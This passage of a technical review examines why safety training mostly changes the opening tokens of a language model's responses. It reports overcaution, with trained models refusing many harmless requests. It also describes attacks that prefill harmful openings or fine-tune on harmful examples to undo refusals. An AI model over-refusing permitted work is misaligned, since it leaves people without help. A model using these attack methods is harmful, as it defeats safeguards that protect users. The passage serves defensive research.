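| Correct answer | Second step right, after a right first step | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.128 |

The difference is 1.5 because stopping after the first token gives a length of 1, while continuing gives 2 or 3 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. With the same training method, the training signal can therefore fall on the opening, the decision to stop, or the steps in between, depending on what the reward measures.

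A length reward can also spread its signal over many positions. In the earlier example of a model that stops with a probability of 0.02 at every position, the gradient on the $k$-th decision to continue is $0.98^k$. This is 0.98 at the first position and still 0.36 at the fiftieth, and it falls only because fewer responses get that far.

Young also derives a version for outcomes that become clear gradually. Let $I_t$ be the variance in $Q_t$ due to the choice of token $t$, averaged over the preceding text. These variances add up to the variance of the reward over whole responses. In the length example, the first decision accounts for 82 per cent of the total and the second for 18 per cent. The size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to $\sqrt{I_t}$, so the gradient is small at positions that hardly affect the outcome.

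### Whether the opening really settles the outcome

The formula is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it. To explain why safety training changes the opening most, Young must also assume that early tokens usually determine whether a response is harmful. The paper gives refusals as an example but doesn't measure how early in a response this is determined.

Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiment supports the premise for refusals. However, prefilling a bare apology was much less effective than prefilling a full refusal phrase, so the first couple of words don't fully determine the rest of the response.

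The premise that the opening completely fixes the harm score is harder to defend for responses that begin by complying. Training a model to recover from such an opening makes sense only if a later refusal can reduce the score. If it can, the opening doesn't fully determine the score, and the gradient at later positions isn't zero.

The gradient at later tokens can still be tiny. In the refusal example, suppose a response that starts by complying has a 1 per cent chance of turning into a refusal later and earning the full reward. The gradient for that later refusal is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.005, a fiftieth of the gradient at the first token. Once training has raised the chance of refusing at the first token to 99 per cent, the model rarely reaches the point where it could recover, and the gradient falls to about 0.0001. This weak and shrinking gradient explains most of what Young wants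 to explain, and it doesn't require an exact horizon.

A model's predictions at a position can also change even if the gradient there is zero. Young first derives a limit on the final divergence at each position as if every position had its own parameters. This limit is proportional to $I_t$ when the reward has little weight. In an appendix, Young drops the assumption of separate parameters, so updates driven by the opening can change later predictions too. Young proves that this late change is unrelated to harm, but the proof assumes that the harm is already certain by then, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

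Young reports no experiments, but the appendix suggests a test. After a harmful opening, a safety-trained model should differ measurably from its base model at late positions but be no more likely than the base model to start refusing there. A clear rise in late refusals would count against the premise. To test the broader rule, researchers could sample several continuations from each position, estimate $I_t$ from their rewards, and check whether the divergence after training follows the same curve.

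The safety method in *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) nearly meets the premise by design. It has Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B first assess the user's intent, then write a label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then reply. In one version of the training, GRPO rewarded the correct label as long as a reply followed. The reward is almost fully determined once the label appears, so Young's rule predicts almost no signal in the reply.

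By default the training also covered the reply, but Ma and colleagues found that it mainly affected the short deliberation before the reply. Even before training, models forced to write REFUSE always went on to give a safe reply. A general tendency to change early tokens could produce a similar pattern, since the deliberation comes first. Young's rule predicts more specifically that a longer assessment would move the change later, along with the decision.

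### Why SFT and DPO need another argument

SFT has no reward, and it trains on responses written in advance. At a given point in the text, its average push on the logit of token $v$ is

$$p_{\text{data}}(v) - p_{\text{model}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{data}}$ is how often the training examples continue with that token. The push depends on the mismatch between the examples and the model, whether or not the token matters to the outcome. If the examples always say "I can't assist" and the model gives "assist" a probability of 0.3, its logit gets a push of 0.7. That is more than the 0.5 at an opening the model already gets right half the time. Reinforcement learning with a reward for refusing would leave the wording alone.

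DPO also trains on fixed text, and it gives every token in a pair the same weight. Young's gradient result therefore doesn't apply to it directly, although Young presents the paper's conclusions as covering DPO. PPO and DPO do share a theoretical optimum. At that optimum, the implicit reward equation derived by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gives a log-ratio of zero for any token that leaves the expected outcome unchanged. The ideal model under either method therefore matches the reference model once the outcome is certain. With limited data, DPO may produce a different model, as in Xu and colleagues' three-response example.

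The covariance rule applies to the first update of SFT or DPO if the starting model wrote the training text. Suppose a developer samples responses from a model, keeps only the refusals and runs SFT on them. The average gradient at the start is then Young's covariance divided by the proportion of responses kept. If both responses in every DPO pair come from the starting model, the first update follows the covariance between each token's score function and the response's chance of winning a comparison. As training continues, the model changes while the text doesn't, so the rule gradually becomes less accurate.

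This supports the earlier suggestion that SFT changed more tokens than RLVR largely because another model wrote its training text.

With DPO, developers can also influence where the training signal falls by how they construct the preference pairs. In *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization* (2026), the two responses in a pair differ only in a few details. The gradient from their shared opening cancels, and the paper gives a condition under which the altered details dominate the rest of the gradient. That condition is demanding, because with three altered tokens and 200 shared ones, the gradient left at each shared token must be below about 0.9 per cent of the gradient at an altered token.

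Even an exact account of DPO's signal wouldn't fully determine the change. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, approximate the effect of one small DPO step on the two responses as

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and the angle brackets measure how far they point the same way. If $g_w$ has size 1, $g_l$ has size 2 and their inner product is 1.5, the changes are −0.5 and −2.5. Both responses become less probable, although training asked for the preferred one to rise relative to the other. Individual tokens affect one another in the same way.

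### Why confident predictions contribute little

A language model converts its logits into probabilities with the softmax function. For a training token $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logit of any token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v = y] - p_v$$

where the first term is 1 for the training token and 0 for all others. The size of the whole gradient is always between $1 - p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.99 has a gradient of about 0.01, while one at 0.1 has a gradient of at least 0.9. If a response becomes predictable after its first few words, the early tokens will have larger gradients for this reason alone.

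The gradient on the parameters also depends on how sensitive the logits are to the parameters, which may vary by position. Measurements suggest that the softmax factor matters in practice. *GMTS* (2026) finds that when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is trained with DAPO, the size of a token's gradient rises roughly in line with the entropy of the model's prediction. Yoon and colleagues, in their work on ConfPO, find that improbable tokens have larger gradients, which also fits.

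The *GMTS* result comes from text that the model wrote, where a confident prediction is usually followed by a token the model had given a high probability. In an SFT example, a confident prediction can be followed by an improbable token. If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 99 per cent and the example has "I" instead, the entropy is low but the gradient is large.

### The argument from autoregressive consistency

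*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the softmax gradient to explain why SFT and DPO mainly change the opening of a response. The explanation assumes *autoregressive consistency*, which means that a base model already continues whatever kind of response it has begun, whether a refusal or a harmful answer. Formally, after some position $t_c$, the base model gives every next token in the training response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

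Their first proposition is that, if the assumption holds, the model's late predictions respond only weakly to changes in its parameters, with a gradient below $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. Because of the same factor, a confident prediction contributes little to updates and is also hard for other tokens' updates to change, which partly answers the objection about shared parameters. Their second proposition is that, in SFT and DPO, most of the loss gradient therefore comes from tokens up to $t_c$.

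Small gradients on individual late tokens aren't enough to establish the second conclusion, because there are many late tokens and their gradients can add up. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the paper's limit allows each late token in SFT a gradient of up to about $0.14C$, or $28C$ for 200 tokens whose gradients all point the same way. One opening token can contribute at most about $1.4C$ if the same $C$ applies there. The actual total for late tokens could be far smaller than $28C$, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that the opening dominates.

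To check the assumption that models settle into a response, Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each token of 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. For both kinds of response, the probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. This pattern is consistent with the assumption, but the exact tokens had probabilities of only around 0.5, and the researchers accept that the results support a softer version of it.

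The softer version doesn't support the same theorem. If later tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the softmax part of their gradients still averages between 0.5 and 0.71, however the probabilities vary between tokens. For an opening token, the softmax part can't exceed 1.41, so it could make early tokens at most about three times as influential as later ones. A response has far more later tokens, so the opening would dominate only if the later tokens' gradients largely cancelled each other out.

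The gradients from different training examples might well cancel. Suppose half the refusals in the dataset continue with "that" and half with "this", and the base model also gives each a probability of 0.5. Every example produces a sizeable gradient, but the average is zero because the model already matches the data. The explanation works better if it assumes that the base model continues refusals in the same proportions as the training examples, which doesn't require near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues didn't test this assumption, and it is less likely to hold if the examples have an unusual house style.

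They also prove that, over many training steps, late predictions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's if the parameters move little enough in total. If the sensitivity limit, $C$, also applies to the opening, the same condition limits how much the opening can change. With a tolerance of 0.1, the probability of a refusal at the first token could rise from 0.10 to no more than about 0.26. The theorem therefore doesn't cover training that turns a model from usually complying to usually refusing, unless the opening is much more sensitive to the parameters than later positions are.

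In another experiment, the researchers inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal and let chat models continue. The models usually continued the harmful content, even after a long stretch of refusal. This shows that a safe opening doesn't guarantee a safe response, but it is weak evidence that training changes some positions more than others. The refusal and the harmful passage were both in the preceding text, so a tendency to stay consistent with that text doesn't predict which one a model will follow. Models whose training had changed every position might also have continued the harmful content.

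A direct test would measure the gradient at each position during safety training and then the divergence afterwards, but Lyu and colleagues report neither. The best existing evidence is the Qwen Pilot Team's finding that SFT on reasoning text raised divergence throughout the response. This fits the idea that SFT changes a model wherever the model had given the tokens in the training examples low probability.

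### The incomplete-learning account

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that all training by next-token prediction gives later positions a weaker signal, so safety training ends before it has fully changed the model's preferences there. They apply this claim to SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and give two reasons for it.

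Training probably doesn't change later tokens less because their longer contexts dilute the gradients. That explanation would be plausible for older recurrent networks, which pass information along one token at a time. In a transformer, every prediction goes through the same number of layers, and attention connects each position directly to all earlier ones. If long contexts weakened learning enough to explain the difference, pretraining should suffer too, yet base models generally predict text better when they have more context.

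The second reason, which is partly right, is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters affecting them receive gradients from many terms in the loss. *AlphaToken* (2026) describes how, in both SFT and DPO, the loss on a later token sends gradients back through the model's internal states at earlier positions. These gradients train the model to process early text in a way that helps it predict later text, but they don't train it to choose particular early tokens.

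Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but their experiments compared finished models instead. They counted *base-favoured tokens*, the vocabulary items that the base model considers more probable than the safety-trained model does. On harmful requests with an adversarial opening, they found about 45 at the first three positions and 35 from the sixteenth position onwards. On ordinary requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most of these tokens were punctuation, formatting marks and common words.

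Base-favoured tokens are by definition less probable in the safety-trained model than in the base model, so they aren't necessarily signs of incomplete learning, although Bach and colleagues interpret them that way. If training moved nearly all the probability to a single refusal word, almost every other token would be base-favoured, and the count would be highest where learning was most complete. The count also ignores the size of each difference. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to a conflict between the two models' preferences and the lower late counts to insufficient training, so almost any result would have fitted their theory. They also compare the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of release rather than from safety training.

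Training appears to have changed later positions too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the measured KL divergence from the base model was about 1.8 nats per token early in the response and about 0.5 later. At those rates, five early tokens would contribute 9 nats to the total divergence, and 100 later ones would contribute 50.

In a further experiment, researchers intervened while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was generating a response. They lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the instruct model did, in proportion to the gap, which exaggerated the existing difference between the two models. When the first four tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, this intervention reduced the share of harmful responses from 47.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Results on most standard benchmarks changed little.

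This result is evidence against a harm horizon of four tokens or fewer, because exaggerating the change from safety training shouldn't have made the model safer if training had left it unchanged after the opening, or had changed it only in ways unrelated to harm. The result suggests that safety training also made a safety-related change to later predictions, but one too weak to have an effect without being exaggerated. Applying the penalty only from the fiftieth token onwards would show whether that change extends far into the response.

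## Whether early change means shallow alignment

In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that the safety training of chat models at the time was *shallow*, meaning that it changed the base model's predictions mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to start a refusal. They called alignment *deep* if a model could also recover after a response had begun badly. These definitions aren't exact opposites, because the first is about where predictions changed and the second is about what the model does. A model could change a lot at late positions without learning to recover, or it could learn to recover through a few small changes.

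The argument that early divergence means shallow alignment has three steps: the tuned and base models differ mainly in the first few tokens, training taught the model nothing at the positions where they agree, and safe behaviour therefore depends on the opening tokens.

The claim about where the models differ is broadly right for chat models if it refers to the average divergence per token, not the total. It poorly describes SFT on long reasoning text, which raises divergence throughout the response.

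### What agreement between the models can show

Once a refusal has begun, a base model will usually continue it, so training has little left to change in the later tokens. Agreement between the base and tuned models on those tokens therefore doesn't show that training failed to teach something.

Suppose two safety-trained models both begin a refusal at the first token 99 per cent of the time when given a harmful request. If the response starts to comply instead, model A completes the harmful answer 95 per cent of the time and model B only 10 per cent. On their own refusals, both models could match the base model at every token after the opening, so their divergence curves would look identical. The difference would appear only when the models were tested on responses that had already started to comply.

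Qi and colleagues did use such text when they scored the chat models on harmful answers. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leaves every later token at probability 1. The whole answer then has zero probability, but the model would complete it if the first token appeared.

They also explain why ordinary training might leave the later tokens unchanged. People who write SFT examples don't naturally start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, harmful starts become too rare to provide much signal, as in the earlier refusal example.

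Even on harmful text, though, low average divergence can hide a few decisive tokens. Suppose a base model has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking off a harmful answer at the end of each sentence, and training raises this to 10 per cent. The KL divergence at each sentence end is about 0.37 nats. If sentences are 20 tokens long and nothing else changes, the average is only 0.018 nats per token. A graph of average divergence by position would be nearly flat, even though over 20 sentences the trained model breaks off 88 per cent of the time ($1 - 0.9^{20}$), compared with 2 per cent for the base model.

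The remaining premise is about behaviour, so it needs a behavioural test. Safety behaviour can fail when a response does not open as trained. Qi and colleagues began Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses with the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. It responded harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time after five such tokens and 57.0 per cent after 40, but never did so on the same requests when it wrote the opening itself.

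The opening therefore strongly affects whether a response is harmful, but doesn't fully determine it. After 40 harmful tokens, 43 per cent of the responses still scored below the top harmfulness score, the only one counted as harmful. Comparing this with the base model's rate on the same text would show how much of the resistance came from safety training. Bach and colleagues made a model safer by exaggerating its differences from the base model later in the response, which also suggests that training had some effect beyond the opening.

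### Training a model to recover partway

If the problem is that training never covers a bad start, one remedy is to include bad starts in the training data. Qi and colleagues did this with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases the model learned to refuse immediately. In the other half, the text began with between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the model learned to write the refusal from there. The loss covered only the refusal:

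$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $r$ is the refusal, and $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The refusal often starts mid-sentence, so neither human writers nor the model would normally produce such an example.

The researchers couldn't repeat Meta's original safety training, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. They included harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after this training.

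| Harmful tokens already in the response | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 57.0 | 4.5 |

Extra practice at ordinary refusals probably doesn't explain this improvement, because the original model already refused nearly all direct requests. Instead, the model apparently learned to abandon harmful answers after starting them. Its divergence from the base model on the later tokens of harmful answers also rose considerably, so in this experiment the measure of where predictions changed agrees with the test of behaviour.

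The training also helped against two kinds of attack that don't supply any of the response, though less completely. On HEx-PHI, the success rate of one fell from 36.5 to 18.4 per cent, and that of the other from 54.9 to 11.3 per cent. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval falling from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

All four tests in the table fall within the 1 to 100 tokens that the training covered, so they don't show whether the model would recover after more than 100 tokens. Recovery is also only a partial success if the harmful part of the answer has already appeared.

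### Protecting the opening from later training

Qi and colleagues' other remedy accepts that safety depends on the opening and tries to preserve it. Developers often let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. The researchers changed the SFT loss so that early tokens could move only a limited distance from the original model. In the gradient, their method multiplies the usual term for each token by the weight

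$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning. The weight is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical, and shrinks as the training token becomes more probable than it was. The constant $\beta_t$ controls how quickly it shrinks. The researchers set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others.

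Suppose fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight has fallen to about 0.02, so training on that token has almost stopped. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.89. The customer's data can therefore change the body of a response almost freely, but not its opening.

These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, as percentages of harmful responses on HEx-PHI:

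| Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary SFT | Constrained SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics problems | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With the constraint, the model still learned most of what it could from the harmless data. Its score for dialogue summaries was 50.1 with the constraint and 51.7 without. The constraint reduced its mathematics accuracy more, from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent, but Google's Gemma chat model did no worse with the constraint on the same data.

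This is good evidence that when fine-tuning weakens refusals, much of the effect comes from changes to the opening, but it isn't evidence that the constrained model is safe beyond the opening. The constraint hardly limits changes to later tokens, and a model trained on harmful examples may have become more willing to continue a harmful answer while still refusing to start one. Measuring how the model continues after a harmful opening would settle this.

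### Spreading the change through the reasoning

A reasoning model's reasoning can also contain harmful details even when its final answer is a refusal. Rewarding only a safe response may not fix this. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO and a single safety reward, 98.8 per cent of its final answers on one benchmark passed the safety check, but only 27.3 per cent of its reasoning did.

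The SAVeR² method starts with SFT on 100 harmful prompts. The example responses assess the request, identify its intent, explain the danger, refuse and offer a safe alternative. GRPO then rewards the model for assessing safety in its reasoning, avoiding harmful content throughout, keeping its answer consistent with its reasoning, and giving a useful reply. Because a harmful detail anywhere can lower the reward, later tokens still affect it, and by Young's covariance rule they should also receive a training signal.

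Training also includes mathematics, coding and general reasoning tasks. If the safety gradient $g_s$ points against the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

To a first approximation, the safety update then does not harm reasoning. This limits which abilities training affects, but not which token positions it changes.

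| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Average safety score | Reasoning judged safe | Average general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0 | 24.6% | 65.5 |
| GRPO, single reward | 78.7 | 27.3% | 61.8 |
| PPO, single reward | 83.5 | 46.0% | 62.1 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 77.9% | 64.8 |

Sun and colleagues also measured per-token KL divergence from the model before training. It stayed high throughout responses to safety prompts and very low on general ones. Training can therefore change a model at many positions for one kind of request while changing little for others.

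It is less clear that the sustained divergence represents deep safety. Short responses drop out of the average, and the method also teaches a distinctive format. A model that has learned to assess, justify and redirect will differ from its earlier version throughout the response, whether or not it could recover from a bad start. The improvement in the reasoning is stronger evidence of a change beyond the opening, since harmful reasoning can occur anywhere.

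The training also raised the average rate at which the model refused harmless requests on three benchmarks, from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. The rate rose only to 22.3 per cent when training included harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. High divergence on safety prompts can therefore partly reflect unwanted caution.

### Moving the decision to a later token

Ma and colleagues' method, ShallowDefend, instead keeps the change concentrated but moves it from a refusal phrase to an explicit label. The model writes this label after assessing the user's intent.

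On five benchmarks of multi-turn conversations, the average share of safe responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 59.9 per cent to 66.3 with the instruction to assess and decide, and to 90.4 after training with a reward for the correct label. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 46.1, 71.8 and 93.4 per cent. Both models also refused more often on XSTest, a test of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama's refusals rose from 10.0 to 20.4 per cent and Qwen's from 7.2 to 26.4.

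Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained copy given the same instruction. The KL divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded away. The researchers concluded that they had moved the effect of safety training from the opening phrase to the assessment and decision.

However, the researchers scored text that the original model wrote without the instruction, so it was a direct reply with no assessment or label. They marked the decision's position using the trained model's own responses. The peak therefore can't show what happens when the trained model reaches a decision. It does show that the trained model's predictions had changed beyond the first few tokens, at least on text that skips the expected format. The researchers could test the claim directly by scoring the trained model's own responses and aligning them at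 the label.

Their behavioural experiments are more informative. When they replaced the model's assessment and label with a fixed text ending in COMPLY, the untrained models became much less safe. The trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, and one version of Llama was almost as safe as when it chose its own label. So training must have changed the reply as well as the label, even though the reward for that version of Llama did not depend on what the reply said. Updates to shared parameters could have caused this.

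The researchers also tested what happened when the text after a REFUSE label was already harmful. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of harmful tokens. The trained Llama model's safety lasted longer and declined gradually, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than its untrained version. The same method produced quite different depths of alignment in two models that both scored above 90 per cent on ordinary safety tests.

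Of the changes Ma and colleagues tried, leaving out the label while keeping the assessment reduced safety the most. Leaving out the assessment reduced it much less. A concentrated change can be effective, but they acknowledge that it can still fail if something goes wrong after the decision.

### Keeping safety training narrow

Other researchers worry that safety training changes too much. A model can lose some of its ability in mathematics or coding when training also alters predictions unrelated to safety. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained models on only 50 vocabulary tokens.

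Their teacher is a copy of the model with a "refusal direction" added to its internal activations, which makes it refuse everything, including harmless requests. The researchers chose the 50 tokens by having the teacher refuse harmless requests and counting which tokens' probabilities were raised most relative to the original model. The student writes its own responses to 100 harmful prompts, and training moves its probabilities for those 50 tokens towards the teacher's.

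| Model | Harmful responses, before | Harmful responses, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.68 | 71.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.90 | 69.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.61 | 62.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.64 | 63.18 |

General ability barely changed. Training on the whole vocabulary instead gave all four models a lower average score on mathematics and coding, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. The safety gains were clear for the Qwen models but small for the Llama ones.

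SafeSteer limits training to a few tokens in the vocabulary but applies the loss at every position in the response, so the model could learn to write "illegal" or "harmful" late in an answer. The selection of tokens depended on how much of the teacher's refusals the researchers counted. Counting only the first token selected mostly openers such as "I" and "Sorry", while counting the first seven made words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal" and "unethical", prominent. Li and colleagues call this a step towards deep alignment, but their safety tests use ordinary harmful requests and don't show whether the model recovers from a bad start.

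A narrow change can greatly increase harmful responses. In one failed experiment, the original Llama 3 8B wrote the text used to choose the training tokens, and most of the chosen tokens were paragraph breaks. Training on them raised harmful responses on one benchmark from 1 to 75 per cent. The researchers attribute this to Llama's shallow alignment, which they say prevented it from keeping up a refusal. But the requests used to produce the text were harmless, so the original model had no reason to refuse. A simpler explanation is that ordinary answers contain few words of refusal to choose from.

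Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EOPSA*, looked for the safety-related part of the signal in on-policy self-distillation, the method behind Fu and colleagues' OPSA. The teacher in this method is a copy of the student with an instruction to refuse. About 8 per cent of tokens accounted for more than 80 per cent of the KL divergence between the two.

The researchers then sorted these high-divergence positions by comparing the two models' most probable tokens. They counted a position as safety-critical if the teacher's token moved the response towards refusal (such as "But" in place of "The"), checking for risk, or words such as "illegal". The remaining positions involved function words, changes unrelated to safety, or cases where both models ranked the same token first but gave it different probabilities.

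| Positions with high divergence | Share of these tokens | Share of their divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | 29.0% | 48.3% |
| Other | 71.0% | 51.7% |

The average safety-critical token had about 2.3 times the divergence of the others, but more than half of the divergence at these positions came from tokens the researchers judged irrelevant to safety. The safety-critical tokens made up about 2 per cent of the whole response and held roughly 39 per cent of its divergence. A large difference between two models at any position is therefore an unreliable sign of a safety-related difference.

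These figures measure how an instruction changes a model's predictions, not what training changed. The sorting is also approximate. If both models rank "I" first but the teacher gives it a much higher probability, the difference counts as irrelevant, even though it may well concern refusal.

EOPSA trains only on the safety-critical tokens, about 2 per cent of those generated. It also limits the length of the student's responses, because the teacher's corrections become less useful as a bad response continues. To set the limit, Liu and colleagues let the teacher take over the student's responses at various points and measured how often it still produced a safe completion. This rescue rate dropped sharply as the student's text grew longer. As training improved the student, the teacher could rescue longer responses, and the method raised the limit.

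Qi and colleagues successfully trained recovery after as many as 100 tokens by supplying a finished refusal, whatever the model would have written at that point. This difference in training explains the seeming conflict with the falling rescue rate, since EOPSA's teacher has to generate the recovery itself and is influenced by the preceding text just as the student is. Liu and colleagues report that their method was safer and preserved reasoning better than training on every token, with about half the computation for generating responses.

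Narrow training is compatible with deep safety because training can be narrow in several ways. SAVeR² changes predictions throughout the response but mainly for safety prompts, while SafeSteer trains on a small part of the vocabulary at every position. A model might need only a few changed tokens to recover from any bad start, if it could produce them wherever they were needed.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

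The debate over safety is part of a broader one about what post-training teaches. In 2023, LIMA proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that a language model learns most of its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a small amount of data for alignment, as Li and colleagues summarise it in their study of reasoning models.

Lin and colleagues' results, including their success in prompting base models with a few examples, seem to support this for ordinary chat. But the amount of training data doesn't determine how many tokens change. A few hundred examples could teach a model to write only in capital letters, which would change nearly every token without adding any knowledge.

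Li and colleagues object that the hypothesis does not extend well to reasoning. They found disagreement late in reasoning models' responses and concluded that reasoning ability is "not as superficial" as instruction following. The conclusion may be right, but late disagreement is weak evidence for it, because a model could keep writing words such as "wait" and "perhaps" throughout a response without improving the answer.

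They also used the pattern to reduce the computation needed to generate text. A large reasoning model writes the first few tokens of selected sentences and continues until a smaller model's predictions repeatedly agree with its own. The smaller model then finishes the sentence. On four sets of mathematics and science problems, this kept 86 to 100 per cent of the large model's performance and reduced the theoretical computation by 30 to 50 per cent. Much of a reasoning text evidently doesn't need the large model. But the tokens the large model supplies may be the ones that require its ability, so this result doesn't show that the ability is superficial.

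### Three meanings of "shallow"

Much of the disagreement arises because "shallow" and "superficial" can mean that training changed few tokens, that its effect is easily undone, or that it taught the model no new ability.

Divergence measurements and token swaps can test whether training changed few tokens, but not how durable the change is. Qi and colleagues' recovery training extended the change to many later positions, and the model became much less likely to give a harmful answer after a harmful opening. It also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data. Training on harmful examples could still undo its safety, though sometimes less than in the original model. By contrast, their constraint on fine-tuning made the original refusals far more durable without extending them to later positions.

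The same experiments show that a behaviour can be "easily undone" in two ways. It may disappear after a few steps of further training, or it may survive in the model but fail when the response opens unexpectedly. As an example of the first, six training steps on harmful examples raised the harmful response rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Protecting a model against one kind of failure doesn't guarantee that it is protected against the other.

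Whether training taught a new ability depends on what the base model could already do. In the Qwen Pilot Team's mathematics experiments, swapping a small share of tokens recovered the whole gain in accuracy, and most of the changed predictions favoured tokens that were already likely under the base model. This could mean that training made the model better at choosing among solutions it could already find, or that it learned to combine familiar steps in ways it rarely had before. Sampling the base model many times on each problem would help to distinguish these explanations. If at least one sample was correct for nearly every problem that the trained model solved, the ability was probably present before training.

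Safety training isn't necessarily defective if it adds no new ability. Base models can already continue a refusal, so training has to make them refuse when they should, including after a response has started badly. A model can fail at this no matter how many tokens in its responses training has changed.
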